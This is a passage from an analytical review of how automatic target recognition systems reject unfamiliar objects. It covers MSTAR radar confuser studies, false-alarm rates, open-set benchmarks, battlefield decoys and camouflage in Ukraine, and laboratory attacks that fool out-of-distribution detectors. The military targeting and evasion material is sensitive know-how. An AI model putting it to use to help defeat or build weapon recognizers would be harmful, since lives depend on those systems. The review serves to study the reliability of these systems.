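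These averages combine two very different vehicles. In Novak and colleagues' tests at 0.5 m, rejection worked very well for the M35 and very poorly for the HMMWV. Most of the accepted HMMWV images were labelled as the M113, a tracked armoured personnel carrier, with 37 such errors at 0.3 m, 115 at 0.5 m and 145 at 1.0 m. This is possibly because the two vehicles are of similar length and the details that distinguish them disappear at coarse resolution. The same confuser can therefore be a far unknown at one sensor setting and a near unknown at another.

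The classifier also rejected vehicles that it should have identified. One of the test T72s had fuel drums mounted on its rear, unlike the T72 used for the templates, and the classifier rejected 39 of its 255 images at 0.3 m. It rejected only 4 of the 251 images of another T72, which lacked side skirts. The tank with the drums accounted for most of the 55 false rejections at that resolution, and its rejection rate of 15% was well above the overall false-rejection rate of under 4%. Worrell, Parker and Bryant (1997), in *Class separability assessments and MSE algorithm robustness*, likewise found that for some vehicle types, radar signatures differed considerably from one vehicle to another.

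A stricter threshold would reject more HMMWVs, but it would also wrongly reject more T72s with drums. Improving both results requires a better image or a better score. Novak and colleagues used superresolution, which sharpens the radar image before classification. It raised the number of confuser images rejected from 438 to 471 at 0.3 m and from 197 to 323 at 1.0 m, but the classifier still accepted 62% of HMMWV images at 1.0 m.

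Distance has a similar effect on cameras. Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, trained networks on five vehicle types and tested them with three others, using ordinary and thermal images. With the highest class probability as the score, AUROC fell from 0.96 at 1,000 metres to 0.90 at 3,000 metres on ordinary images, and from 0.94 to 0.86 on thermal images. The results varied by several points with the choice of unknown vehicles, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

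### Clutter over 30 square kilometres

Confusers are rare compared with everything else a radar picks up. To measure false alarms from clutter, Novak and colleagues ran the whole chain on about 30 square kilometres of natural and man-made background. They used images with 1.0 m resolution, at which they expected one Global Hawk, a high-altitude drone, to cover 140,000 square kilometres a day. The last column of the table scales the false detections up to that area.

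| After this stage | False detections in the trial | Targets still detected | False detections per day over 140,000 km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 905 | 95% | 4.2 million |
| Discriminator | about 30 | 90% | 140,000 |
| Template classifier | 3 | 80% | 14,000 |

The chain removed more than 99% of the false detections and missed one target in five. This was an impressive result for 1997, but at 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre, one aircraft would still produce 14,000 false alarms a day, or one every six seconds. If 1,000 vehicles of the ten known types were in the area searched that day, the system would find 800 of them, and about 5% of its alarms would be correct.

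The figure of 14,000 is also very uncertain because it is based on three false alarms. If false alarms occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is 0.6 to 8.8 per 30 square kilometres, which corresponds to a daily total of 2,900 to 41,000.

Even this range is too narrow, since it covers only chance variation within the same kind of terrain. All the clutter came from one collection, and a port or a rocky desert could produce a very different rate. Novak and colleagues also took the false-alarm rates for their chosen settings from curves drawn from this same clutter, which tends to make results look better than they would on new terrain. Estimating the rate to within about 20% would take around 100 false alarms, or 1,000 square kilometres of imagery, for each kind of terrain.

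The complete system would probably produce fewer false alarms, because its design included filters that the trial left out, such as one that ruled out unsuitable terrain and one that compared new images with earlier ones. Analysts would also review the candidates and could order a second look at 0.3 m resolution. The designers planned for two analysts and a supervisor to produce a report within five minutes of receiving the data, so the filters would have had to remove most of the 14,000 before a person saw them.

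However, the three false alarms do not include confusers, which Novak and colleagues tested separately. The full chain used a faster version of the classifier that searched fewer templates, and this version accepted 121 of 390 confuser images (31%). In areas with many trucks, vehicles that are not on the list could easily cause more false alarms than the terrain does.

The trial also shows a conflict between covering more ground and rejecting unfamiliar vehicles. The classifier rejected confusers best at 0.3 m resolution, but the projected daily coverage assumed 1.0 m. The radar covered more ground in less detail, so the fourth kind of widening (more inputs, with rarer targets) made the second kind (more kinds of unknown) harder to handle.

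### From ten vehicles to twenty

The sponsors of the Lincoln Laboratory system then asked for a version that could recognize 20 vehicles. In *Performance of a 20-target MSE classifier* (1998), Novak, Owirka and Brower compared template classifiers for 10 and 20 vehicles on high-resolution images. A companion paper, *An efficient multi-target SAR ATR algorithm* (1998), made the same comparison at medium resolution.

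For a template classifier, the direction of one effect follows from the design. Let *e<sub>j</sub>* be the difference between a new image and template *j*, and suppose the classifier accepts the image if its best match is close enough:

$$\min_j e_j \le t$$

Going from 10 vehicles to 20 raises the number of templates from 720 to 1,440. Extra templates can lower the minimum but never raise it. If the threshold *t* stays the same, the classifier still accepts every confuser image it used to accept, and it may also accept some it used to reject. Lowering *t* can compensate, but then the classifier rejects more known vehicles with unusual equipment, such as the T72 with fuel drums.

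A longer list can also help, since adding the HMMWV would have removed the worst confuser in the 1997 trial. The argument also does not apply to neural networks, because their features change when engineers retrain them on more classes.

### Confusers kept out of training

A group led by David Casasent ran a series of rejection tests on MSTAR images in the 2000s. Ramamoorthy and Casasent (2004), in *Classification and rejection of MSTAR data*, used features that do not change when a vehicle shifts within the image. They tested two confusers from earlier studies, two new ones, and images of clutter. Patnaik and Casasent (2007), in *SAR classification and confuser and clutter rejection tests on MSTAR ten-class data*, used filters designed to respond to one vehicle across a range of angles. They reported that the method generalized well from three vehicle classes to ten.

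The best feature of the 2007 tests is that Patnaik and Casasent kept all confuser, clutter and test images out of both training and validation, the stage at which engineers tune settings such as thresholds. If engineers tune a threshold on the same confusers they use in the final test, they measure only how well the system rejects those confusers, and it may respond quite differently to a new one. Unlike most earlier studies, theirs also did not assume that the direction the vehicle faced was known. These precautions make the tests fairer but don't make up for the small number of confusers.

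### Familiar vehicles under changed conditions

MSTAR's planners knew that battlefield images would differ from training images. In *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) listed the changes that the programme would test and warned that such changes can profoundly affect a vehicle's radar signature. For example, the radar could view the vehicle from a different angle, the crew could turn the turret or add equipment, or something could hide part of the vehicle.

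Much of the later research used easier conditions. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) describes the standard MSTAR test, in which training images have a depression angle of 17 degrees and test images have one of 15 degrees. For most vehicle types, both sets show the same individual vehicle. Tests under extended conditions use angles of up to 45 degrees, different versions of a vehicle, added noise, or artificial obstructions that hide up to half of the vehicle. The survey counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the extended ones, which makes results hard to compare between papers.

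A vehicle of a known class should get the same label under all these conditions. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a familiarity score can separate changes that matter from changes that don't. They trained networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicles with heavy artificial noise, then measured the distance from each new image to its nearest training example in the network's last hidden layer. They flagged an image as an outlier if this distance was greater than for 99% of the training images. The table gives the range over four networks they examined closely.

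| Test images | Flagged as outliers | Correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| New simulated images with the same noise | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated images without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real images from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real images from 30 degrees, two vehicles | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of household objects | 100% | no correct name |
| Random noise | 100% | no correct name |

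The detector was perfect on far unknowns, but it poorly predicted whether the network would name a known vehicle correctly. Among simulated images, it flagged the most when there was no noise, yet the networks named over 90% of those noise-free images correctly, including the flagged ones. On real images from similar angles, the detector flagged fewer images and the networks made more errors. At the steeper angle, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate. It correctly named 80% of its 109 flagged images, so discarding them would have lost 87 correct answers.

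Among real images from similar angles, all four networks were 11 to 24 percentage points less accurate on the flagged images than on the rest, so the scores did contain some information. Rainey and colleagues nevertheless concluded that outlier detection is not a good proxy for whether the network can do its task. They report that a second way of measuring outliers gave similar results, but they left the figures for a later paper. The steep-angle results are less certain because they come from 114 images of two vehicles.

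The opposite failure occurred in a US Air Force test that became public in 2021. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental recognition program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for multiple missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, said that the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, although its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data. Military Times later cited the test in an article about why Ukrainian drone makers leave the final decision to strike to a human.

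Simpson did not give the number of images, explain how the program computed its confidence, or identify the sensors as radars. The test also changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles at once, so his account does not show which change caused the failure. The missiles were the kind of object the program was supposed to find, so this was not a test of unknown classes. But confidence is the most common rejection score, and here it stayed high when accuracy collapsed. Under Chow's rule from the first section, a program that is 90% confident should name its target unless the penalty for a wrong name is more than ten times the penalty for a rejection. With a true accuracy of 25%, it should reject whenever the penalty for a wrong name is more than a third larger than the penalty for a rejection.

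### Recognizing the ground instead of the vehicle

The backgrounds of MSTAR's images make its results harder to interpret. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf report that these backgrounds are strongly correlated, so recognizers can achieve high recognition rates even with the target removed. This can happen when most images of a vehicle show it on the same patch of ground, because a network can learn the ground instead of the vehicle and still label the images correctly.

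There is some evidence that ordinary networks use the background to recognize vehicles. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents heatmaps of the image regions that most influenced two networks trained on MSTAR. The ordinary network responded to parts of the background, while the other, whose first layer used patterns derived from the physics of radar echoes, responded mainly to the vehicle. Heatmaps from a few images are weak evidence on their own, but they agree with the more direct finding that networks can still identify a vehicle's class after the vehicle is removed from the image.

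Rainey and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. Their simulated images had plainer backgrounds than the real ones, and networks trained on them without added noise had an average per-class accuracy of 11–26% on real images. Adding heavy noise during training raised this to 73–92%. They presume that the noise made the networks less sensitive to the background and to individual pixels, but they did not test this separately, and the simulated vehicles may have differed from the real ones in other ways.

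A network that relies on the background can accept or reject a vehicle for the wrong reason. It may reject an unknown vehicle in a test only because the vehicle stands on different ground, then accept the same vehicle in use if the ground looks familiar. It may also reject a known tank that has moved to another field. Some researchers crop the images or cut out the vehicle to prevent this, but Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf note that the crop size varies between papers and that some background often remains.

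### Open-set radar studies since 2024

Researchers have recently applied open-set methods developed for photographs to MSTAR. They usually train on some of the ten vehicles and treat the others as unknown. The results depend heavily on which ones they leave out of training.

Lee and Kim (2024) tested five ways of dividing the same ten vehicles in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*. One of their scores was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from a class's average, adjusted for how widely the class spreads in each direction. They set each class's threshold from the training images alone.

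| Known classes | Unknown classes | Openness | AUROC | Unknown images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1, BMP2, BRDM2, BTR60, BTR70 | D7, T62, T72, ZIL131, ZSU23 | 18% | 0.910 | 80% |
| D7, T62, T72, ZIL131, ZSU23 | 2S1, BMP2, BRDM2, BTR60, BTR70 | 18% | 0.449 | 9% |
| 2S1, BRDM2, BTR60, T62, T72 | BMP2, BTR70, D7, ZIL131, ZSU23 | 18% | 0.716 | 40% |
| The seven others | 2S1, BMP2, BTR70 | 9% | 0.463 | 1% |
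| 2S1, BMP2, BRDM2 | The seven others | 32% | 0.918 | 22% |

Swapping the known and unknown vehicles lowered AUROC from 0.910 to 0.449, which is worse than guessing. In the second row, the average unknown vehicle looked more familiar than the average known one. Openness, calculated here with the formula from the first section, did not predict this drop. It was the same for the first three divisions, and the division with the highest openness had the best AUROC.

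Lee and Kim proposed a new score based on differences between pairs of feature lists. It raised AUROC from 0.449 to 0.631 for the second division and from 0.463 to 0.871 for the fourth, but lowered it from 0.910 to 0.869 for the first. The new score is therefore less sensitive to the choice of vehicles, but the drop from 0.869 to 0.631 after a swap is still large.

The thresholds were even less stable than the scores. For the first division, Lee and Kim also varied the amount of training data. With all of it, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.929, but the threshold was so lenient that the system rejected only 9% of unknown images. With a tenth of the data, the AUROC was 0.849, and the system rejected every unknown image but handled only 2% of known images correctly. Neither system would be usable with its threshold, although both would look reasonable judged by AUROC alone.

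Measured images are expensive to collect, so Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and a partner university, examined whether more computing could replace them. In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, they trained up to 25 networks on simulated radar images and combined their outputs. The networks learned to name ten vehicles and to respond weakly to three sample confusers. Images were scored by the average strength of the response in each network's last hidden layer, and those with weak responses were rejected. The test used real images and included confusers absent from training.

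| Networks | Real training images | AUROC | Known vehicles correctly named | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.823 | 43% | 41% |
| 25 | 0 | 0.797 | 35% | 32% |
| 1 | 250 | 0.912 | 86% | 71% |
| 25 | 250 | 0.952 | 92% | 74% |

Averaging 25 networks helped only when their training data included some real images. Without real images, the 25 networks did worse than a single network on every measure in the table. Adding 250 real images to the training data improved rejection far more than adding 24 networks. Averaging cancels out errors that differ between networks but not errors they all share, and networks trained on the same imperfect simulation will share many.

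Although AUROC was 0.952, overall accuracy was only 74% because it counts confusers as an eleventh class and depends on a specific threshold. The column for correctly named vehicles leaves out both confusers and rejection. When Flynn and colleagues included them, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points, mainly because the system accepted many confusers and assigned them to two of the ten known vehicles. The previous section described a similar concentration of errors for near unknowns. Training a further network on the combined outputs helped the system reject more confusers and raised overall accuracy to 76%, while AUROC barely changed, at 0.951.

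Three studies extend rejection to other radar tasks. *GEPC* (2026) reverses the usual roles by treating patches of open sea as familiar and patches with ships as unfamiliar. This design is sensible where clutter makes up most of the input, because examples of it are plentiful, but the detector can only show that something is there, not what it is. *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification* (2026) applies open-set recognition to drones, using the small frequency shifts that moving parts such as rotors add to a radar echo. It draws a boundary around the known drones, then groups the rejected ones so that operators can tell several new types apart. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) tests OpenMax on one-dimensional radar profiles under jamming and reports that known and unknown targets remained well separated. Its measured data cover only three classes, so the domain is narrower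 than MSTAR's, although the signals are much noisier.

### What three unknown vehicles can show

Xiao and colleagues used a typical open-set benchmark, with seven MSTAR vehicles as known classes and the BMP2, BTR70 and T72 as unknown ones. Their method achieved 89.0% accuracy, counting both correct names and correct rejections, compared with 73.7% for OpenMax. A simpler method, which rejected images whose highest raw score was low, achieved 86.7%, so most of the gain over OpenMax did not require the new method. The unknowns are a fairly demanding test because the known vehicles include the BTR60 and the T62, close relatives of the BTR70 and the T72.

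A test like this can show that one method beats another on the same split of known and unknown vehicles. Lee and Kim's results suggest that even this ranking might change with a different split, and there are 120 ways to choose three unknown vehicles from ten.

It can show much less about unfamiliar vehicles in general. Suppose the three unknown types were a random sample of all the types that a radar might encounter, and the recognizer reliably rejected all three. If it actually fails on a share *q* of all types, the chance that none of those turns up in the sample is

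$$(1-q)^3$$

The chance of a perfect result on three randomly chosen unknown types stays above 5% until *q*, the share of types on which the recognizer fails, reaches 63%. At the usual 95% confidence, a perfect result on three types therefore does not rule out failure on more than half of all types. Taking more images of the same three vehicles does not help, because 255 images of one truck still test only one type. To show that a recognizer fails on fewer than 5% of types, testers would need perfect results on 59 randomly chosen unknown types, or on 299 to show that it fails on fewer than 1%.

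The calculation favours the benchmark because the MSTAR vehicles were not chosen at random. Eight of the ten are Soviet-designed armoured vehicles, and the other two are a truck and a bulldozer. The set includes no buses, cranes or combine harvesters, and no decoys built to match a template.

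## Decoys and other inputs chosen by an opponent

A decoy is harder to reject than a confuser because its maker can copy the features the recognizer relies on and ignore the rest. An unarmed foam drone can pass for an armed one on radar even if anyone standing next to it could tell the difference.

An error rate measured on accidental unknowns therefore does not carry over to decoys. Let *q<sub>i</sub>* be the chance that a recognizer accepts unknown type *i*, and let *w<sub>i</sub>* be that type's share of the test. The test reports the first of these quantities, and an opponent with a free choice of type gets the second:

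$$\sum_i w_i q_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_i q_i$$

In the Lincoln Laboratory trial at 0.5 m resolution, the classifier accepted 39% of confuser images overall but 75% of those showing the HMMWV, so an opponent would have copied the HMMWV. A purpose-built decoy could be accepted even more often, since it could match the templates better than any vehicle that resembles them by chance.

The opponent does not have to know how the recognizer works. If 1% of designs get through and the results are independent, an opponent who tries 300 designs has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then copy it. The opponent does need some feedback on which designs work, such as seeing a missile wasted on a decoy.

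Opponents can also disguise a real target so that the recognizer rejects it. A stricter threshold stops more decoys but makes this disguise easier, so an opponent can exploit whichever error the designers chose to tolerate.

### What a decoy costs each side

The usual case for decoys is economic. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) judges a decoy by whether the enemy spends more on engaging it than the decoy cost, and whether it gives its own side freedom of action. Maurin served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk and later founded a company that develops decoys, which gives him a commercial interest in them.

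Russian air raids on Ukraine mix armed drones with unarmed decoys built to look similar on radar. Maurin puts the price of a decoy below $10,000 and that of a Western surface-to-air interceptor at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a $10,000 decoy spends 50 times as much as the attacker, but one who uses Ukraine's $2,500 Sting interceptor drone spends a quarter as much.

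The price of an interceptor also determines how much the defender needs rejection. Suppose an armed drone does $2 million of damage if it gets through, and interceptors always hit. Firing is worthwhile whenever the chance that an incoming drone is armed exceeds the interceptor's price divided by $2 million. That cut-off is one in four for the $500,000 missile and one in 800 for the $2,500 interceptor drone, so a defender with enough cheap interceptors can shoot at everything.

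Now suppose that half the drones are decoys, and that an extra sensor would expose 80% of them but also mistake 5% of armed drones for decoys. With the expensive missile, the sensor saves an average of $200,000 in ammunition per incoming drone and adds about $37,500 in net losses from letting armed drones through. With the cheap interceptor, it saves $1,000 and adds about $50,000. The sensor therefore saves money overall only with the expensive missile, and these figures leave out the price of the sensor itself. The calculation would be very different for a strike on the ground, where hitting the wrong object may kill people.

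Attackers can also make an ordinary weapon look more important than it is. Russia has fitted dummy missiles to some Shahed attack drones, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*. A few Shaheds had carried real air-to-air missiles since late 2025. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronics expert, expected every interceptor unit to go after such a target and said defenders needed a way to identify the fakes.

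### Decoys in the war in Ukraine

Maurin describes one deception first-hand. On the night of 5 January 2025, his command post did not know whether a trench near Pokrovsk was still in Ukrainian hands. Knowing that Russian forces were listening, he pretended over the radio to be in the trench and asked for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person leaving a bunker to search the trench. The false signal changed what people did. Maurin wants future deception to target automated classifiers too, but he calls that effect "my proposal, not an observed result". He sells decoys, so he would have good reason to report a success against classifiers if he had seen one.

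Physical decoys have also fooled people. In January 2026, a drone from Rubicon, an elite Russian unit, hit what looked like an F-16 fighter at an air base about 200 km behind the front, and some Russians celebrated. The newsletter Trench Art, in *There Are A Bunch Of Fake F-16s Sitting Around In Ukraine* (2026), pointed out that the drone's video showed the aircraft was fake. The decoy fooled those spectators and presumably whoever ordered the strike, but this is not evidence that software picked the target.

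Decoys in air raids exploit the limits of both the sensor and its crew. Ukrinform, citing an Associated Press investigation, reported that unarmed drones looked the same on radar as armed ones and made up more than half of those sent against Ukraine. The sources were Beskrestnov and an unnamed person familiar with Russian drone production. Ukrainian crews know that many of the drones are harmless, but they have seconds to decide which. The share of decoys among the drones launched does not show how many decoys drew fire.

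Other reports describe what decoys were meant to do more than what they did. Defense Express, in *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, reported in December 2026 that Ukrainian drone operators had come across a dummy launcher in plain view near much better hidden equipment. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, described mannequins in Russian trenches and suggested that an AI system could mistake one for a soldier, though this is not a recorded case.

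Nobody can calculate a success rate from such reports, because they cover only incidents somebody noticed and chose to publish. The incidents include at least two deceptions of people and a routine deception of radar crews. None of the reports establishes that software working alone accepted a decoy.

One likely reason is that few drones in this war have chosen their own targets. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes Russian drones that home in on a target after an operator has selected it. As late as July 2026, Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* stated that every drone so far had needed at least one human operator.

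Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes one exception. It reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed a single test two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Two Russian soldiers died. If that was the whole instruction, the drones had little to reject, since anything they found counted as a target.

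A Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two other people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026) reported in The New York Times that it crashed into a wall while trying to reach a petrol station. Investigators recovered an unencrypted Nvidia computing module from the wreckage. According to dev.ua, its memory held terrain images for navigation and templates of targets the software was trained to recognize, including propane tanks. People had sent the drone to the area of the petrol station, and its software apparently selected the exact target. The investigators were all on the Ukrainian side, but physical wreckage is still better evidence than a manufacturer's brochure. The published findings do not establish whether the software could classify an object as unknown, and correctly recognizing a propane tank would not have protected the people nearby.

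### Striped trucks

Russia has also tried to make real vehicles unrecognizable. In June 2026, Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks* that Russian military vehicles had appeared in bold stripes resembling the "dazzle" camouflage of First World War ships. Todd Humphreys, who works on navigation and machine vision at the University of Texas, explained in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the classifier's training images.

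If an opponent paints stripes on a truck, a recognizer that rejects everything unfamiliar would fail to identify it as a truck, which is what the opponent wants. This is the third kind of widening from the first section, more variation within a known class, except that here the opponent chooses the variation.

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to stop working once engineers retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles. Maurin writes that a decoy may work when a system first encounters it, but that a system trained on confirmed fakes will recognize them. Whether an opponent stays ahead then depends on how quickly it can repaint a truck and how quickly the other side can collect images and retrain. Both men give informed opinions, but neither reports a measured recognition rate for striped trucks or decoys.

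### Leaving the strike to an operator

Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's estimate, though an unflattering one. His company leaves the final strike to an operator, mainly to avoid hitting civilians, and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the paper said the same. Matviyuk thinks autonomous targeting suits large offensives against targets the opponent has not tried to hide.

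American figures show a similar pattern. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven, the US military's targeting software, was about 60% accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are old for this technology and do not measure performance against decoys.

The fake F-16 suggests that decoys can fool operators too, but people and software tend to make different mistakes. Stripes that confuse a classifier do not hide a truck from a person watching the same video, so a decoy has to be better to fool both than to fool only one.

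This safeguard may not last. In 24 Канал's *Это вопрос времени* ("It's a matter of time", 2026), the head of the Ukrainian arms maker Trident Group said that full independence from human operators depends on time and the technological race with the enemy, not on principle. Jamming adds to the pressure for autonomy, because a drone that loses its radio link also loses its operator.

A Swedish demonstration limited the system in another way. In January 2026, a small BAE Systems drone running software from Scaleout flew over a snow-covered test range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. Nobody intervened during the flight. But InternetUA reported in *Без втручання людей* (2026) ("Without human intervention") that people had defined the mission and its limits, and that they kept a continuous link to the drone and a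 pilot on standby. Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone also relied on a map people had drawn.

Confining a drone to a mapped area gives it fewer chances to make a mistake because it meets fewer unfamiliar objects, but the software gets no better at rejecting the ones it does meet. Scaleout describes a similar system, on a different aircraft at the same Swedish site, that looks for a fixed list of target types such as missile launchers and command vehicles. A convincing dummy launcher inside the mapped area would be as much of a problem as it would be without the boundary. InternetUA notes that BAE's own press release about the event left out the hit. It mentions no decoys on the range, and one successful strike on a real vehicle does not show how well the software rejects them.

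### Small changes that defeat detectors

Researchers can measure in the laboratory what battlefield reports leave out. They change an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, aiming to make the detector classify an unknown image as familiar or a known one as unfamiliar.

*Perturb-and-Compare* tested a common score in this way. The score is entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the known classes. A network that puts nearly everything on one class has low entropy, and the detector treats its input as familiar. *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (2024) gives these AUROC values for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes:

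| Known classes | No changes | Known images altered | Unknown images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.899 | 0.474 | 0.138 | 0.027 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.799 | 0.369 | 0.144 | 0.022 |

An AUROC of 0.138 means that the detector rated an altered unknown image as more familiar than a real known image 86% of the time, so reversing its scores would have separated the two groups fairly well. The last column is less realistic because an opponent usually controls either the decoys or the disguised targets in a given encounter, not both. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) makes this point and recommends altering one group at a time.

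Some detectors that don't use entropy share this weakness. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) attacked three better detectors: ODIN, the improved score of Liang and colleagues; one that used the Mahalanobis distance, which also appears in the radar studies; and one trained on sample outliers. It found that all three "fail drastically" even when only very small changes to the input are allowed.

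An opponent can start from an input that looks nothing like the target. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) altered images unlike anything in the training data to get them classified under a label of the attacker's choice. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and protected by MagNet, a detector of tampered images, up to 97.3% of the altered images both escaped detection and received the chosen label. Against another such detector, unfamiliar images needed smaller changes than familiar ones for a similar success rate.

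Most of the defences train the detector on altered images. ALOE alters both the known images and a set of sample outliers during training. The 2020 study found that it clearly improved detection under attack while leaving accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged, and that adding ODIN helped further. ATD, proposed in the 2022 study, combines features that resist small changes with artificial unknowns. Its designers report satisfactory results in every attack they tried, all of which changed each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255. That is good evidence about changes of that size, but someone making a decoy has no reason to keep the changes that small.

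MixDiff, the method from the 2024 paper, makes the same change to a new image and a similar known image, then compares how the network's answers change. The idea is that a false resemblance should be easier to disrupt than a real one, and the experiments supported this. *Better the Devil you Know* cites earlier work in which attackers got past MagNet by adapting to it, so a defence that beats an attack designed for an older detector may still fail against an attack designed against the defence itself.

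These percentages do not apply directly to a battlefield. A laboratory attacker can set every pixel and often has a copy of the network, while a decoy maker has to shape a physical object that a camera will see from an unknown angle in unknown weather, and may never learn which model the drone carries. But the laboratory attacker has to keep the changes invisible, whereas a decoy can look as strange as its maker likes, as long as the recognizer accepts it and no person checks.

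### Whether more sensors restore rejection

A decoy built for one sensor may fail against another. Painted stripes, for example, change how a vehicle looks on camera but do not cool its engine. UNITED24 Media's *Russia revives WWI dazzle camouflage to evade Ukrainian AI drones* relays this argument from a Ukrainian defence outlet, which expects that a paint pattern will not affect thermal cameras. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) is more cautious, saying that the effect depends on how the drone combines its cameras and on whether the paint itself reduces heat or comes with thermal camouflage. The physics is sound, but these are arguments rather than trial results.

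How the system combines its sensors also matters. Suppose a camera and a thermal sensor each accept 20% of decoys and 95% of ordinary trucks, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that stripes reduce the camera's acceptance of trucks to 40% but don't affect the thermal sensor.

| Rule | Decoys accepted | Ordinary trucks accepted | Striped trucks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 20% | 95% | 40% |
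| Both sensors must accept | 4% | 90% | 38% |
| Either sensor may accept | 36% | 99.8% | 97% |

Requiring both sensors to agree works well against decoys, which must then fool both, but it lets a disguised truck escape by fooling only one. Accepting a detection from either sensor has the opposite effect. A system could instead learn how much weight to give each sensor, but it would need examples of decoys and disguised trucks, and the opponent controls the supply of those. A 2019 article in War on the Rocks argued that detectors of fakes also need genuine examples for comparison, which an adversary will try to withhold or contaminate.

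The 4% in the table also assumes independence, which a decoy maker can undo by imitating both signals at once. A second sensor may still help by making decoys too expensive to use in large numbers. This seems to me the best argument for adding one, though it doesn't show that the system would reject any particular decoy.

Checks on movement and context have similar limits. A system that rejects everything motionless will reject mannequins, but it will also miss soldiers lying in wait and parked vehicles. A careful analyst might notice that the dummy launcher was suspiciously easy to see, but the fake F-16 stood on an air base, where a real one should be.

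Context also helps only if the records behind it are accurate. On 28 February 2026, an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people. Military Times reported that, according to CNN's sources, the target coordinates came from outdated intelligence. The building had once stood inside a naval compound, so a check against the old records would have shown a match.

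## Image benchmarks as the number of classes grows

Radar researchers have mostly tested rejection with ten or twenty vehicles. Photo datasets have hundreds or thousands of labelled classes, so researchers can add known classes and measure how rejection changes.

### How an image benchmark works

Researchers usually train a network on one image dataset, then mix that dataset's test images with images from a second dataset that shares no classes with the first. A detector scores every image, and AUROC or FPR95 measures how well the scores separate the two groups.

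The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues tests rejection of unfamiliar images with 10, 100, 200 and 1,000 known classes. The sets of 200 and 1,000 classes come from ImageNet. The near unknowns for these two sets are SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-picked images. The far unknowns are images of plants, images of textures, and OpenImage-O, a varied set of photographs.

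Small design mistakes can make the task far too easy. Like Patnaik and Casasent in their radar tests, Zhang and colleagues tune detectors without using the unknowns from the final test, a precaution earlier researchers often skipped. An earlier version of their benchmark gave some detectors training examples of classes that later served as unknowns. They write that this silently turned the test into ordinary classification.

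### Highest probability and highest raw score

The simplest familiarity score is the highest class probability after the softmax step. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, argued that this score is less reliable when many classes look alike. For example, a network may assign nearly all its probability to sled dogs but split it among three breeds. The highest class probability is then low even though the image is familiar, so the detector wrongly classifies it as unfamiliar.

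One proposed alternative to softmax probability is the highest raw score before softmax, called the maximum logit. Suppose a network has two classes, "husky" and "teapot". It gives a photograph of a husky a raw score of 10 for "husky" and 1 for "teapot", and it gives a photograph of an unfamiliar kitchen tool 1 for "husky" and 4 for "teapot". Engineers then add two classes for breeds similar to huskies. The husky photograph scores 9.8 and 9.6 on these, and the kitchen tool scores 1 on both.

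| | Husky (known) | Kitchen tool (unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, two classes | 99.99% | 95% |
| Highest probability, four classes | 40% | 87% |
| Highest raw score, either list | 10 | 4 |

With two classes, both methods rate the husky as more familiar than the kitchen tool. With four, the highest probability rates the kitchen tool as much more familiar, while the raw scores still correctly rank the husky higher.

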